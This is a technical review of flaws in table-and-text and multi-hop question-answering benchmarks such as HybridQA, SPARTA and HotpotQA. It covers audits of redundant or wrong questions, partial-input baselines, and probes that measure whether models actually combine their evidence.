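Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *SPARTA*, looked for the same weakness in HybridQA and in TAT-QA, FinQA and MultiHiertt, three benchmarks of numerical questions about financial documents. They checked 100 random questions from each development set and found errors in 21 of those from HybridQA. In 11 of the 21 (52.4%), the table and a passage gave the same fact, so one of the two was enough. Park and colleagues call this redundant modality. For example, if the judoka's biography mentions that he carried the flag in Rio de Janeiro, nobody needs the table to find the host city.

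The table gives the results as numbers of questions, worked out from their percentages.

| Benchmark (100 questions each) | With any error | One source is enough | Some right answers missing | Wrong or unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridQA | 21 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| TAT-QA | 30 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| FinQA | 17 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| MultiHiertt | 26 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

Park and colleagues give FinQA's error rate as 27% in one place and 17% in another. Their breakdown by type of error fits 17%, so 27% is probably an error. They also list 21% for OTT-QA without a breakdown, and may have carried the figure over from HybridQA.

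TAT-QA stands out because 29 of its 100 questions can be answered from one source. This may be because the text of a financial report often repeats figures from the table next to it. Such questions are less of a problem in TAT-QA than in HybridQA, since a question that asks for a calculation still tests the calculation when its figures appear in both the table and the text.

The samples are too small to show whether HybridQA is worse in this respect than FinQA or MultiHiertt. HybridQA's count of 11 in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 6% to 19%. The auditors were also not neutral, because they were presenting their own benchmark, for which they report a 0% error rate. They do not say how many people judged the questions or how often those people agreed.

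Other evidence suggests that they did not exaggerate much. Chen, Zha and colleagues asked crowd workers to answer 500 HybridQA test questions, and the workers matched the reference answer exactly 88.2% of the time. That is roughly the score one would expect if about 10% of the reference answers are wrong or incomplete, as the audit suggests. *Hybrid Graphs for Table-and-Text based Question Answering using LLMs* (2025) includes a separate check of 100 HybridQA questions. Its system, ODYSSEY, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, got 41 of them wrong by exact match. The researchers blamed the dataset for 7 of these errors. In another 17 cases the answer was right but worded differently, such as "hosted by Regis Philbin" instead of "Regis Philbin".

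These two checks cover only wrong and missing answers. They miss questions with redundant sources, because people and models get those right. The best comparison for redundancy is the OTT-QA team's own count of 13 single-hop questions in 100, which is close to the audit's 11, and the team had no reason to make its collection look bad.

The audit may undercount the questions that need only one source. Park and colleagues define redundancy as the same fact appearing in both the table and a passage. An auditor who applied that definition strictly would have missed the fake question about the runner, which has no repeated fact but can be answered from the biography alone because only one flag bearer was a runner. The rate of single-source questions may also be higher in the training set, because the development set has a larger share of hard questions than the collection as a whole. Chen, Zha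 and colleagues classed 35% of all questions as hard, partly by how little a question resembled the passage with its answer, but drew half of the development and test questions from that group.

None of HybridQA's controls targeted repeated facts, and workers were unlikely to notice them. With 44 linked passages of roughly 94 words each (the average in OTT-QA), a table comes with about 4,000 words of text. A worker who spent 12 minutes on the whole task, including writing six questions, could not have read most of it.

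### Writing the query before the question

Park and colleagues avoid the problem by deciding in advance whether each fact will appear in a table or in text. They put all the facts for a subject into a single database, then keep some of its tables as tables and give the model the facts from the others only as text.

Park and colleagues divided the facts between tables and text for three subjects. For films and medicine, they started from public databases and turned the rows of some tables into sentences with templates written by hand. The model gets the sentences in place of those tables, so no fact should appear in both forms. For basketball, the text is a set of existing reports on NBA games, whose facts other researchers had already put into tables and checked. Park and colleagues added six public datasets on matters such as salaries, awards and drafts. The separation is probably less strict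 for basketball, since a reporter can mention that a player is a center, which is also in the table.

A language model then writes queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. A query can contain another query, and each nested query counts as a hop, so the builders can choose the number of hops beforehand. POSTECH's *About SPARTA*, the project's web page, breaks down an example: which point guards drafted between 2000 and 2005 made more than four three-pointers, more than eight field goals and more than one steal in a game? The inner query uses a table to list the point guards drafted in those years. The outer query uses the reports to find games with those statistics and keeps only players on the list. The answer is Chris Paul.

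On its own, the model often writes queries that no row satisfies. Park and colleagues had it start with the innermost query and run the query again after each addition. If a new condition leaves no rows, a program removes conditions until the query returns some, identifies the condition that excluded them, and prompts the model to rewrite only that one. In their example, the model lowers a minimum salary from $800,000 to $600,000. Finally, a second language model turns the finished query into an English question, and running the query gives the answer. Because the database returns every matching row, correct answers are less likely to be missing than when a worker writes down the first one they find.

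Three graduate students who knew SQL then checked the questions and corrected them where needed. This took 1,493 minutes for 3,300 questions, or 27 seconds each. Park and colleagues compare this with 6,600 minutes for the same number of HybridQA questions. That figure matches the two minutes HybridQA's workers spent writing each question and leaves out the five reviewers' time. The 1,493 minutes leave out the work of setting up the databases and templates. Computing needs were modest, with 1,100 basketball queries taking about 5,900 calls to a language model and eight hours. Without the repair step, the 600 nested queries among them would have needed 8,253 calls instead of 4,722.

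### Harder questions can still have shortcuts

Park and colleagues tried the new questions on two systems designed for HybridQA, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5. ODYSSEY links the table and the passages in a graph and lets the language model move through it. HProPro has the language model write a program that computes the answer. Both systems received the tables and passages they needed, so neither had to search for them. The table gives F1 scores.

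| System, with GPT-5 | HybridQA | SPARTA, all questions | SPARTA, tables only needed | SPARTA, table and text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODYSSEY | 69.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 28.6 |
| HProPro | 70.5 | 40.4 | 45.2 | 16.3 |

Both systems lost 30 points or more, and they did worst when a question needed text as well as tables. But even SPARTA's table-only questions are much harder for them than HybridQA's questions. SPARTA's basketball tables average about 3,300 rows and its film tables about 10,000, compared with 16 in HybridQA, and half of SPARTA's questions ask for a count, an average or similar. The systems were also built for one small table with its linked passages, and Park and colleagues adapted them only slightly. These factors lower the scores without making a question depend on two sources.

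Many SPARTA questions need only one source by design. About 45% contain no nested query, and the published examples of this kind use a single table. One asks who won the NBA's most valuable player award in 1986. A model trained on the web can probably answer "Larry Bird" without the table. Keeping facts out of the text doesn't stop a model from recalling them. Park and colleagues did not run GPT-5 without the tables and texts, so their results don't show how many of its correct answers came from recall. Recall is likely to be a problem for the basketball and film questions, but less so for the medical ones, whose patients seem to be invented.

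A nested query can also contain a hop that makes no difference to the answer. Park and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a question about NBA centers who are taller than the average point guard drafted after 1990 and who had more than eight rebounds in a game. The reader is supposed to calculate the average height of those point guards, which is 73.9 inches. But practically every NBA center is taller than that, so a model that skips the calculation and lists all centers with more than eight rebounds will give nearly the same answer.

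Another question in the SPARTA benchmark is about players who weigh less than 180 pounds, have no record of being a center over 90 inches tall, were born after 1970 and were drafted ninth. Hardly anyone over 90 inches tall weighs less than 180 pounds, so the height condition almost certainly excludes nobody. SPARTA's repair step may encourage such conditions, since it loosens any that exclude too much. The SPARTA paper rejects fully template-written queries partly because they produce empty conditions, such as "not born in Chicago or not born in Dallas", which is true of everyone. Students checked SPARTA's questions for factual errors and for questions that made no sense, and raters scored a sample of the queries for relevance, clarity and naturalness. A condition that excludes nobody can pass all of these checks.

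This fault is easier to find in SPARTA than in HybridQA, which doesn't record the intended steps. Each SPARTA question comes with its SQL query, as the *SPARTA* code repository shows, so builders could delete one condition at a time, rerun the query and discard the question if the answer stays the same.

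## What does it show when text-only and table-only models score poorly?

To show that HybridQA's questions need both the table and the passages, Chen and colleagues tested one model that used only the table, one that used only the passages, and one that used both. The combined model got more than 40% of the questions exactly right, more than twice as many as either of the others.

### Three models for HybridQA

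The table-only model turns a question into a simple SQL query and runs it on the table. It encodes the question with BERT, then predicts the column to read, the condition for selecting rows, and the operation to apply. HybridQA doesn't include correct queries to train on, so for each question, a program found a query that returns the answer.

The text-only model follows DrQA, a 2017 system that finds documents by word matching and then extracts answers from them. The text-only model retrieves five of the passages linked to the table and joins them into one document of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A BERT model then marks the answer in that document.

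The combined model, HYBRIDER, first marks table cells that relate to the question. It marks a cell if the question mentions its value, if the value satisfies a comparison such as "after 2010", or if the question asks for an extreme and the value is the highest or lowest in its column. It also searches the passages by word matching and marks the cells that link to the best matches. HYBRIDER then uses three separately trained BERT models. The first picks a marked cell, the second selects either that cell or another in the same row, and the third finds the answer in the selected cell or its linked passage.

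To find the city where the judoka carried the flag, the search marks the judoka's cell, the first model picks it, and the second moves along the row to the Games. The reader then finds the city in the linked article.

| Exact match on the test set (%) | Answer in a table cell | Answer in a passage | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-only | 14.2 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| Text-only | 8.9 | 25.5 | 19.1 |
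| HYBRIDER | 56.2 | 37.5 | 43.8 |

Crowd workers scored 88.2 with both sources, about twice HYBRIDER's score. Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer from the table or the passages alone, though Min and colleagues had run a similar test on HotpotQA with graduate students.

### Adding up the two single-source scores

The test set has 3,463 questions. The table-only model answered about 287 of them correctly and the text-only model about 661. Chen and colleagues do not report how many questions both models answered, so the combined total could be anywhere from about 661 (19.1%), if the text-only model answered all the questions the table-only model did, to about 948 (27.4%), if there was no overlap.

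Splitting the questions by where the answer appears narrows the range slightly. The table-only model did better on questions with the answer in a cell, and the text-only model did better on the rest. Counting only the better model's correct answers in each group, the two models together answered at least 713 questions, or 20.6%.

HYBRIDER's 43.8% is well above this range, so at least 16.4% of the test questions must be ones that it answered correctly and both single-source models missed. But as much as 63% of its score (27.4 out of 43.8) could come from questions that one source was enough to answer.

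A single-source model's score is a lower bound on what a model can achieve with that source. If one text-only model scores 19.1%, another might still score 40%. The text may settle slightly fewer than 19.1% of the questions, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. For example, if the five retrieved passages are biographies and the question asks for a date of birth, a model that picks one at random will be right a fifth of the time. Even so, 19.1% is well above the 11% of questions in which Park and colleagues found the same fact in both sources.

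### Why these models would have done badly anyway

A low score can come from the questions or from the model. The table-only model could only return answers from the table, but the answers to 59% of the test questions are in a passage. Its operations were limited to finding the largest or smallest value and the latest or earliest date, so it could not count. Its training data was also unreliable, because several queries can return the same answer and the program that generated the queries could not identify the correct one.

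The text-only model read five passages out of an average of 44 per table. Five passages of about 94 words each total about 470 words, which can exceed BERT's limit of 512 tokens once names are split into several tokens, so the model may not have read all of the fifth passage.

The text-only model's reader was probably weak too. Chen and colleagues analyzed HYBRIDER's errors by step and found that its reader succeeded only 61.9% of the time, while each earlier step succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. If the text-only model's reader was no better, the right passage was among the model's five passages for at least 41% of the questions answered in a passage, since the model scored 25.5% on those questions. A better reader would have answered more of the questions for which it had the right passage, though for some it would still need the table to tell which passage to use.

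Chen and colleagues' filter also lowered the text-only score by dropping the questions on which a model that starts with a word-matching search does best. The test set's large share of hard questions probably had a similar effect, since hard questions tend to resemble their answer passages less. The filter improved the collection, but it makes the low text-only score weaker evidence, because both the filter and the model rely on word matching. A text-only model that searches by meaning would have been a more independent check.

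The filter had a limited effect on the score, however. All the filters together removed 8,389 of 78,000 questions. Even if the text-only model could have answered every one of them, and 19.1% of the others, it would have scored about 28% on the unfiltered collection.

Better models can get more out of the same source. In *Representations for Question Answering from Documents with Tables and Text*, Zayats, Toutanova and Ostendorf (2021) used 1,118 real Google queries whose answers are in Wikipedia tables, and allowed their models to answer only from tables. A standard language model trained on both text and tables scored 53.3 F1. Further training on tables alone, together with a way of encoding which cells share a row or column, raised the score to 58.9 on the same questions and tables.

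### Passing the test with a trivial pattern

If the best possible text-only and table-only models both failed, the questions would need both sources, but they might not need the reasoning that the builders had in mind. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. A model decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses left clues to the answer in them, so researchers check such collections with hypothesis-only models and call the examples that these models get wrong "hard".

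Feng and colleagues copied every example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label. A hypothesis-only model is given the same hypothesis with three different labels, so it can't do better than chance. A model given both parts copies the label from the premise and gets every example right.

A premise-only model would expose this trick, so another version hides the label across the premise and hypothesis. The premise contains one code word (A, C or E), the hypothesis contains another (B, D or F), and the label depends on the combination.

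| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. Someone who knows only one code word has a one in three chance of guessing the label, but someone who knows both can look it up without reading either sentence. If a collection consisted only of these nine pairs, premise-only and hypothesis-only models would both score at chance, and the collection would seem flawless even though it requires no understanding of language.

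They then looked for patterns of this kind in the real SNLI. A BERT model scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with only the hypothesis. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equivalent to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors (4.5 out of 29.9 points). In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added noun is "camera". A person would learn nothing from that noun, but children near cameras tend to be smiling in the training data, so the model correctly chose contradiction.

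A hybrid collection could have similar patterns. Suppose workers prefer to ask about the row with the longest linked passages, because there is more to ask about. A model could learn to favour that row without understanding the table or the passages. It would use the table only to match passages to rows, and the passages only to compare their lengths. A table-only or text-only model could not find this pattern. Feng and colleagues therefore treat each partial-input run as a test of one guess about how a model might cheat, and see no way to list all the guesses in advance.

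A high partial-input score also doesn't prove that a model given the full input ignores the rest of it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took SNLI examples that a model could label from the hypothesis alone, or that a simple word-counting model got right, and rewrote the premises so that the right label changed. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and fail. A model trained on the ordinary SNLI, clues included, got about 73% of the 300 rewritten examples right, but only 42% of those whose label had changed from neutral to entailment. Similarly, HYBRIDER may have used the table even for questions that the text-only model answered without it.

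### One model with text, tables and both

HybridQA's three models differ greatly in design as well as in the sources they use, so either difference could explain the gap between their scores. Li, Ng and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *Dual Reader-Parser on Hybrid Textual and Tabular Evidence*. Their system searches Wikipedia for 100 text passages and 100 pieces of tables, ranks them, and gives the top 50 to T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The model writes either an answer or an SQL query that a program runs. They trained and tested the system with text only, with tables only and with both.

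The table gives exact match scores. The models that see tables can write SQL. For the run in the second row, the researchers gave the system extra help with its search.

| Questions | Text only | Tables only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA | 14.5 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| OTT-QA, with linked evidence added | 31.9 | 4.8 | 32.2 |
| SQuAD and WikiSQL, mixed | 34.0 | 26.8 | 47.9 |
| WikiSQL, answer found in both sources | 38.7 | 46.8 | 53.6 |

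OTT-QA's questions are all supposed to need both a table and a text, yet the text-only model scored only 1.3 points below the one with both sources, a difference of about 29 of 2,214 questions. A model without SQL gained even less from the tables, rising from 14.5 to 15.0.

One explanation is that the search rarely found both pieces of evidence, so the combined model had little to combine. To test this, Li and colleagues added the relevant linked passages when the search had found the right table, and added the table when it had found the right passage. The combined score doubled to 32.2, so the search was the main obstacle. But the text-only score also doubled, and the gap between the two shrank to 0.3 points, or about seven questions. Without SQL, the combined model scored only 28.5, worse than text alone.

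The text-only model benefited from OTT-QA's tables without seeing them, because the passages that the researchers added for it came through links from the right table. For example, a question about the flag bearer of 2012 needs the table to identify the athlete, and the added biography makes that step unnecessary. The result therefore doesn't show that OTT-QA can do without its tables. The ordinary run doesn't have this flaw, and its 14.5% is compatible with OTT-QA's own count, in which 27 of 100 questions could be answered from passages alone.

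A reader who saw only the three scores for the mixed collection in the third row might make the opposite mistake and take it for a hybrid benchmark. The collection combines 5,000 SQuAD questions, each written about one paragraph, with 7,764 WikiSQL questions, each written about one table. No question was meant to need two sources. The combined model still beat the better single-source model by 13.9 points, because some questions need text and others need tables.

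A second source can help even when one seems to be enough. The last row covers 3,029 WikiSQL questions whose answer appeared in both the text and the tables the search found. On these questions, the combined model beat the table-only model by 6.8 points, probably because it could still find the answer in one source after missing it in the other.

A combined model should therefore have to beat the share of questions that at least one of the two single-source models answers correctly. For the mixed collection, that share could be anywhere from 34.0% to 60.8%, and the combined score of 47.9% lies inside the range, as do the combined scores in the other three rows for their own ranges. HybridQA does better on this check because HYBRIDER's 43.8% is above the maximum of 27.4%, but that comparison involves three different model designs.

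### What a fair comparison needs

The first requirement is to use the same model in every condition. A model that needs training for the task should be trained separately on the reduced input, because one trained on both sources may score poorly only because it has never seen input with a source missing. A large language model that works from a prompt needs no new training, but it may decline to answer when a source is missing, which would make the benchmark look better than it is.

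*BlendSQL* (Glenn, Dakle and colleagues, 2024) reports refusals to answer in a system where GPT-4 answers HybridQA questions through queries over the table and the passages. The system left 33% of the development questions unanswered, either because the model replied that it lacked the necessary information or because a query failed to run. In a single-source run, the prompt should ask for a best guess.

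The single-source model should also be strong, because its score is only a lower bound on how many questions can be answered from that source, and a weak model sets the bound too low. Li and colleagues' table-only model scored 30.3% on WikiSQL questions when it had to write the answer directly and 40.2% when it could write SQL. Reporting only the lower figure would underestimate how many questions can be answered from the tables alone by about ten percentage points.

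Builders should run each condition twice, once with the evidence supplied and once with the model having to find it. Otherwise a failed search can make it look as if the question needs another source. With GPT-5, HProPro's F1 on SPARTA falls from 40.4 when the evidence is supplied to 22.6 when another program has to search for the tables and passages.

As the OTT-QA run shows, a model given only the right passage can skip the step that was meant to require the table. A fair text-only run on HybridQA would supply all the passages linked to the table, in an order that reveals nothing about the rows. The model would then have to find the right athlete without the table. The passages total about 4,000 words, which was too much for BERT but is easy for current models to read.

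A question-only run is needed to separate reading from memory. If a text-only model scores 25% and the same model scores 20% with no evidence, the text contributed little. *Hybrid Graphs for Table-and-Text based Question Answering using LLMs*, which introduced ODYSSEY, reports such a run for GPT-4 on 500 questions each from HybridQA and OTT-QA. On HybridQA, GPT-4 got 4.6% of the questions exactly right without evidence and 55.4% with the table and passages. On OTT-QA, the figures were 4.9% and 58.9%. OTT-QA is the better test of memory, because many HybridQA questions make little sense without their table. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and a newer model may remember more.

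In the same paper, GPT-4's HybridQA score fell from 55.4% to 45.3% when it received the full table but only a summary of the passages, so details in the text matter for at least some questions. The paper does not test GPT-4 with only the table or only the text. *WikiMixQA* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 questions about tables and charts, also does not test models with only the table or only the chart. It tests them without the evidence, with the right evidence and, for some models, with the whole document.

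Scores are more useful when broken down by type of question. The overall table-only score on HybridQA is low, at 8.3%, mostly because a table-only model can't answer questions whose answer is in a passage. The text-only model's 8.9% on questions with the answer in a cell is more informative, even though it is lower than that model's overall score. To get such a question right, the model must have found the answer in a passage, which suggests that the text repeats the table. Some of these cases may instead be errors by the program that located the answers.

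Breaking the scores down by route would be better still. When a question goes from the table to a passage, a correct text-only answer suggests that the model could skip the table. When a question ends in the table, it suggests that the text repeats the fact found there.

Finally, builders should publish each model's answer to each question. Anyone could then count the questions that at least one single-source model gets right, which would replace HybridQA's range of 20.6% to 27.4% with a single number. They could also find the questions that only the combined model gets right. If this happens with several strong models on the same question, it probably needs both sources, and a person can read it to check whether it needs the intended steps.

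Kaushik and Lipton asked that papers on new systems, not only those introducing benchmarks, report scores with parts of the input removed, because a system that seems to combine its sources better may only have become better at using one of them. Papers on HybridQA have been slow to do this. The best fine-tuned system listed in the 2023 ODYSSEY paper scored 68.4% on the development set, compared with 44.0% for HYBRIDER. Yet in 2024, Glenn and colleagues still cited the single-source scores from 2020 to show that the benchmark needs both sources. Without new single-source runs, we can't tell how much of the 24-point gain came from combining the table with the text and how much from reading the text better.

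## How can one measure whether a model connects its evidence?

A model that gets all its sources may still read each one separately, as in the Cold War example, and single-source runs do not show whether it does. Trivedi and colleagues devised a test for this that uses only the model's outputs, so it works with any model. They run the model twice on each question, each time without part of the gold evidence, and combine the two outputs by a fixed rule that involves no reasoning. If the result is right, the model did not need to connect the evidence.

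### Splitting the evidence in two

The formal version is the DiRe condition, short for disconnected reasoning. Let C be all the passages supplied with a question, and let G be the two or more gold passages among them. Let A and B be two non-empty parts of G, with each gold passage in exactly one part. The model answers once from C without A and once from C without B, with the distractors present both times. The DiRe condition holds if, for at least one way of dividing G, a trivial combination of the two outputs is correct.

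The trivial way to combine the two runs depends on the task. To choose an answer, Trivedi and colleagues keep whichever of the two answers the model is more confident about. If the model also has to name its evidence, they take the union of the passages it named in the two runs.

The table works this through for the Cold War question, with invented confidence scores.

| Passages supplied | Answer | Confidence | Gold passage named |
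|---|---|---|---|
| All except the Cold War passage | India | 0.80 | India |
| All except the India passage | Soviet Union | 0.30 | Cold War |

The more confident answer is India, and the union contains both gold passages. The condition therefore holds for both the answer and the evidence, although the model never received the two passages together.

If the distractors include a passage on Ghana, the model has two candidates when the Cold War passage is missing. It may choose Ghana, which would make the combined answer wrong, or it may choose India, in which case the condition holds by luck.

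Two gold passages can be divided into two non-empty parts in only one way. With n passages, each can go into part A or part B, which gives 2^n arrangements. Two of these leave a part empty, and swapping A and B does not produce a new split, so there are (2^n − 2) / 2 = 2^(n−1) − 1 splits. Three passages have three splits, and four have seven.

Trivedi and colleagues count success on any one split of the supporting facts as disconnected reasoning, because a model may connect some of the facts but not all of them. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country that gained independence when the Cold War began. The gold passages cover the Cold War, India's independence and India's capital, and the distractors describe other capitals but no other newly independent country. A model could pick India because it is the only newly independent country mentioned, then look up its capital. It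 would connect those two facts without using the date the Cold War began.

Assuming the model doesn't answer from memory, only one split reveals the shortcut. When A contains only the Cold War passage, the run without A still has both passages about India, and the model answers New Delhi. The other two splits separate the passages about India, so the model fails. A test that used only those splits would miss the shortcut. But if a test accepts success on any split, longer questions give a model more chances to succeed by guessing.

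### Scoring a model and scoring a dataset

To measure how much of its HotpotQA score a model could get through disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues use a probe, a new set of test inputs in which each question appears twice, each time with a different gold paragraph removed. For each question, they count the lower of the model's ordinary score and its probe score as the disconnected part. A question that the model answers only when it has both paragraphs therefore adds nothing to that part. They attribute the rest of the ordinary score to connecting the evidence.

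One study compared XLNet, a language model from 2019, with its own version of the model that Yang and colleagues published with HotpotQA. The older model is a recurrent neural network (RNN), a much simpler design that reads text one word at a time. XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on answers, but only 17.5 points came from combining facts. The RNN scored 60.2, with about the same number of points from combining facts, so most of XLNet's 12-point lead came from better disconnected reasoning. When the models also had to name the gold paragraphs, XLNet led by 14 points, of which 3 came from connecting evidence.

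A model trained on complete evidence might do badly on the probe just because the inputs look unfamiliar. To check this, Trivedi and colleagues tested each model with no training on the probe, after training on 1% of it, and after training on 5%. The results hardly changed, and the published figures are averages over the three runs. They also built a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot connect evidence across paragraphs. As expected, it scored nearly the same on the probe as on the original questions. The opposite check would need a model already known to connect its evidence, which is what the probe is meant to find.

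XLNet can get the other 54.4 points without connecting facts, though it may not answer the same way when it has both paragraphs. Some of these points also come from lucky guesses, especially on comparison questions. According to Jiang and Bansal, comparison questions make up as much as 21% of the development set, so guessing right half the time could account for up to ten points.

The same probe can also measure a dataset. A builder trains the strongest available model on the probe, so that it learns to make the most of incomplete evidence, and reports its score. On HotpotQA, XLNet trained this way reached 59.8 F1 on answers, 91.2 on naming the gold paragraphs and 75.7 on naming the supporting sentences. Requiring a model to name its evidence therefore gives little protection against shortcuts, because the model can find each piece separately.

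The score of a model trained for the probe is only a lower bound on how far cheating can go, as with single-source models, because a better cheat may exist. Trivedi and colleagues describe this score as an upper estimate, but their one-paragraph XLNet, which scored 67.4 on the original questions, scored about the same on the probe, higher than the 59.8 of the model trained for it.

In *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) ran the probe on four models. Two of them, DFGN and HGN, use a graph to connect information across paragraphs. The table gives F1 scores for answers.

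| Model | Original questions | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 | 47.5 | 26.7 |
| XLNet | 76.2 | 50.3 | 25.9 |
| DFGN | 71.7 | 44.5 | 27.2 |
| HGN | 73.3 | 47.0 | 26.3 |

The differences are almost identical, so the graphs brought no visible gain in connecting evidence. The differences are larger than the 17.5 points that Trivedi and colleagues found, probably because Guo and colleagues first narrowed the ten paragraphs down to the most relevant ones and did not train their models on the probe.

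Without that training, exact match can be misleading for evidence. In the probe, BERT scored 73.9 F1 on naming the gold paragraphs but only 17.3 by exact match. A model that has learned to name two paragraphs will add a distractor when one gold paragraph is missing. In the Cold War example, it might name the paragraph on the 1950 war in both runs. The union then contains three paragraphs, two of them gold, for an F1 of 0.8 and an exact match of 0. By exact match, the model seems unable to cheat, although it found both gold paragraphs separately.

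Guo and colleagues also proposed a training method to reduce disconnected reasoning. During training, the model also sees inputs in which one paragraph, or everything except one paragraph, carries no useful information. This is meant to separate what the model can predict using either part alone from what it gains by combining them. For BERT, the probe score for supporting sentences fell from 64.1 to 54.6, but the answer score fell only from 47.5 to 45.5. For DFGN, the answer score on the probe rose by almost four points.

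### Copies with a passage missing

A model that finds India by elimination gives the same answer with or without the Cold War passage, but a model that connects the passages should detect when that passage is missing. Trivedi and colleagues based a second test, the contrastive support sufficiency test, on this difference. It replaces each HotpotQA question with three copies.

- One copy lacks the first gold paragraph, and the correct response is that the evidence is insufficient.
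- One copy lacks the other gold paragraph, and the correct response is the same.
- One copy has both gold paragraphs but lacks a randomly chosen distractor, so that all three copies have nine paragraphs. Here the model should recognise that the evidence is sufficient and answer the question.

A question with n gold passages needs 2^n − 1 copies (15 for a four-hop question), one with all the passages and one for each way of removing some but not all of them. The model judges whether the passages in each copy are sufficient to answer the question. If it misjudges any copy, it scores zero for the question. Otherwise it gets its ordinary score on the complete copy. A model that calls every copy sufficient, or every copy insufficient, therefore scores zero.

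This test is harder to pass without connecting the evidence, but a model could still check separately whether any passage dates the Cold War and whether any passage reports a country's independence, and judge the evidence sufficient if it finds both. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wrote a probe for the new test too. It measures whether a model can tell which gold paragraphs are present when it never sees them together. XLNet, trained on this probe, scored 40.7 F1 on answers through such disconnected reasoning, compared with 59.8 on the probe for the original questions.

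Part of a drop like this could come from the scoring, which requires three right answers instead of one. To test that, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of every question, each with both gold paragraphs but with one randomly chosen distractor removed. XLNet had to get all three right, and its score barely changed.

The ordinary XLNet also lost about 18 points of exact match on the new test, so the gap between it and the model that relies on shortcuts stayed about the same. Trivedi and colleagues estimate that a person who connects the facts properly would lose only about 6 points, so the gap between such a person and a model that relies on shortcuts should be wider on the new test than on the original questions.

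They also compared their test with the fake documents of Jiang and Bansal, using the combined F1 for answers and supporting sentences. Through disconnected reasoning, a model could score 47 points on HotpotQA with the fake documents, 36 on the sufficiency test, and 33 with both combined. The two methods overlap a good deal, but each blocks some shortcuts that the other misses. The sufficiency test is more practical because a program can create it for any dataset with evidence labels, without anyone writing new text.

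Sato, Tanaka and colleagues used a similar idea for training in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026). For each of 2,400 questions, they made four versions of the evidence: unrelated passages, partial evidence, just sufficient evidence, and evidence with extra material. A small language model trained only on sufficient evidence had the best ordinary score, but it never declined to answer when evidence was missing. When they trained it on all four versions, it declined 93.4% of the time when evidence was insufficient. For 80.7% of the questions, it began to answer exactly when the evidence became sufficient.

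### Deleting a passage leaves a trace

A model may detect a missing passage for reasons unrelated to the chain of facts. Without the Cold War passage, for example, the remaining passages share fewer words with the question. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MuSiQue with a classifier that used only surface features, such as word overlap, passage length and near-duplicates. The classifier rated a complete set of passages above the same set with a gold passage missing about 92% of the time, where chance is 50%. HotpotQA's distractors share many words with the question, so word overlap may be a weaker cue there.

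Changing a passage instead of deleting it almost removes this cue. In the Cold War example, a builder could change India's date from 1947 to 1951, which breaks the link but keeps the same overlap with the question. With changed passages, the same classifier scored about 57%, only slightly better than chance.

However, altering the passages can also make their text less probable. Han and colleagues used a language model to score the probability of each passage's text in 2,214 pairs of original and altered sets made from HotpotQA questions. Although the scoring ignored how the passages fit together, it ranked the original set higher in 99.7% of pairs.

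Their remedy is a control that makes the same change in both passages. If the Cold War also begins in 1951, the text has changed but the chain is intact, and a model that follows the chain should accept it. On MuSiQue, the models that Han and colleagues had trained to spot broken chains still preferred the untouched version 81% to 94% of the time, so they were largely detecting edits. On the same benchmark, a language model without that training, which judged whether the evidence was sufficient, reacted more to broken chains than to edits. On a separate set of 2,276 HotpotQA pairs, the difference was too small to establish.

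### Evidence labels, repeated facts and memory

The probe and the sufficiency test both depend on correct evidence labels. Trivedi and colleagues removed whole paragraphs because they found HotpotQA's sentence labels too noisy. HybridQA has no evidence labels, so neither test applies to it directly.

A benchmark builder without evidence labels can still compare whole sources. For models that take an image with a text, *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) describes how to compute a model's closest approximation that only adds a score from the image to a score from the text. If this approximation is just as accurate, the original model gains no accuracy from combining the two in any other way. For HybridQA, a rough equivalent would be to run the same model once with only the table and once with only the passages, and keep the more confident answer.

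Labels can also be wrong because a fact appears twice. If a distractor also says that the Cold War began in 1947, a model can connect that passage to India after the gold one is removed, and the probe result will count against it. The sufficiency test would also penalise the model for correctly calling the evidence sufficient. Trivedi and colleagues had crowd workers check 115 distractors and found two (1.7%) that could replace a gold paragraph. Each HotpotQA question has eight distractors, so at that rate about 13% of questions would have at least one such distractor.

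The crowd workers' standard may also have been lenient, since about a third of the bridge questions that Min and colleagues checked need only one paragraph, regardless of the distractors. For such a question, one of the two copies labelled insufficient contains enough to answer it, so a model that correctly labels that copy sufficient scores zero.

Memory causes a similar error, because a model that has memorized the date 1947 can meet the DiRe condition even when it did both steps. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe is unfair to such a model. The problem matters more for large language models, which have memorized far more than XLNet had. Bhuiya and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B scored 68.7 F1 on HotpotQA questions and 44.2 on a probe without the paragraph that supplies the bridge entity. They concluded that the model uses shortcuts in HotpotQA, but some of the 44.2 points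 may come from recall.

The rule of keeping the more confident answer can also hide shortcuts. If the model had answered "Soviet Union" with a confidence of 0.9 when the India passage was missing, the rule would have kept that wrong answer instead of "India" and counted the question as needing both passages. The behavioral necessity rate of Tao and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't combine outputs. It measures how often a correct answer disappears when the evidence for one step at a time is deleted.

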